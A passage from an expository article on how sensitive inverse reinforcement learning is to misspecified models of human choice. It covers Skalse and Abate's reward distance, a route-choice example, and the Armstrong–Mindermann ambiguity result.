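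*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rank all courses of action alike, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the person's choice probabilities differ even slightly from the Boltzmann model's, there is no guarantee that the inferred rewards will be close to the true ones. A slightly wrong discount rate (how much the person values later rewards) or a slightly wrong idea of what each action leads to can produce an error of at least about 0.5. These last two results apply to nearly any sensible model of people who plan ahead, so a learner with the correct cluster weights could still make these errors.

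The paper criticises Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the ordinary distance between reward parameters, and near copies show why the choice of distance matters. In the four-route room, the Boltzmann learner's error is 1.10 for everyone who follows the cluster model. If someone prefers the left by 5, the learner infers 6.1 and the robot correctly goes left. If someone prefers the right by 0.5, the learner infers that they prefer the left by 0.6, and the robot goes left when it should go right. The ordinary distance is the same in both cases, while the new distance is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

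But the new distance doesn't measure how much a person loses from a wrong choice. It is also 1 for someone who prefers the right by only 0.01 and would lose almost nothing by being taken left. This is one reason the worst-case theorems sound more alarming than the simulations. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences make nearly the same choices, so a tiny error can lead us to mistake one for the other, but the mistake does little harm. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict, and that a narrower set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results.

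### Learning the model of the person as well

A learner might try to avoid all these errors by inferring the model of the person together with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that choices alone aren't enough for this. In Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, a learner can't recover both from a single dataset, even if it prefers the simplest combination.

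Someone who always picks the option with the highest reward behaves exactly like someone with the opposite rewards who always picks the lowest, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. The Boltzmann model and the cluster model both have this ambiguity, because reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves their choice probabilities unchanged. Designers remove it by assuming that β is positive.

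Choosing between the two models also requires an assumption. Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann model but likes a route less the more copies it has, so that n copies lower its reward by (1/β) ln n. This person makes the same choices as someone who follows the cluster model and doesn't care about copies, in every room, however many trips they make. If the learner assumes that copies don't affect a route's reward, it can tell the models apart by watching how the person's choices change when some copies disappear. Most people would accept that assumption for three paths round an obstacle, but it is less safe for products in a shop, where a buyer may want something partly because few others are like it.
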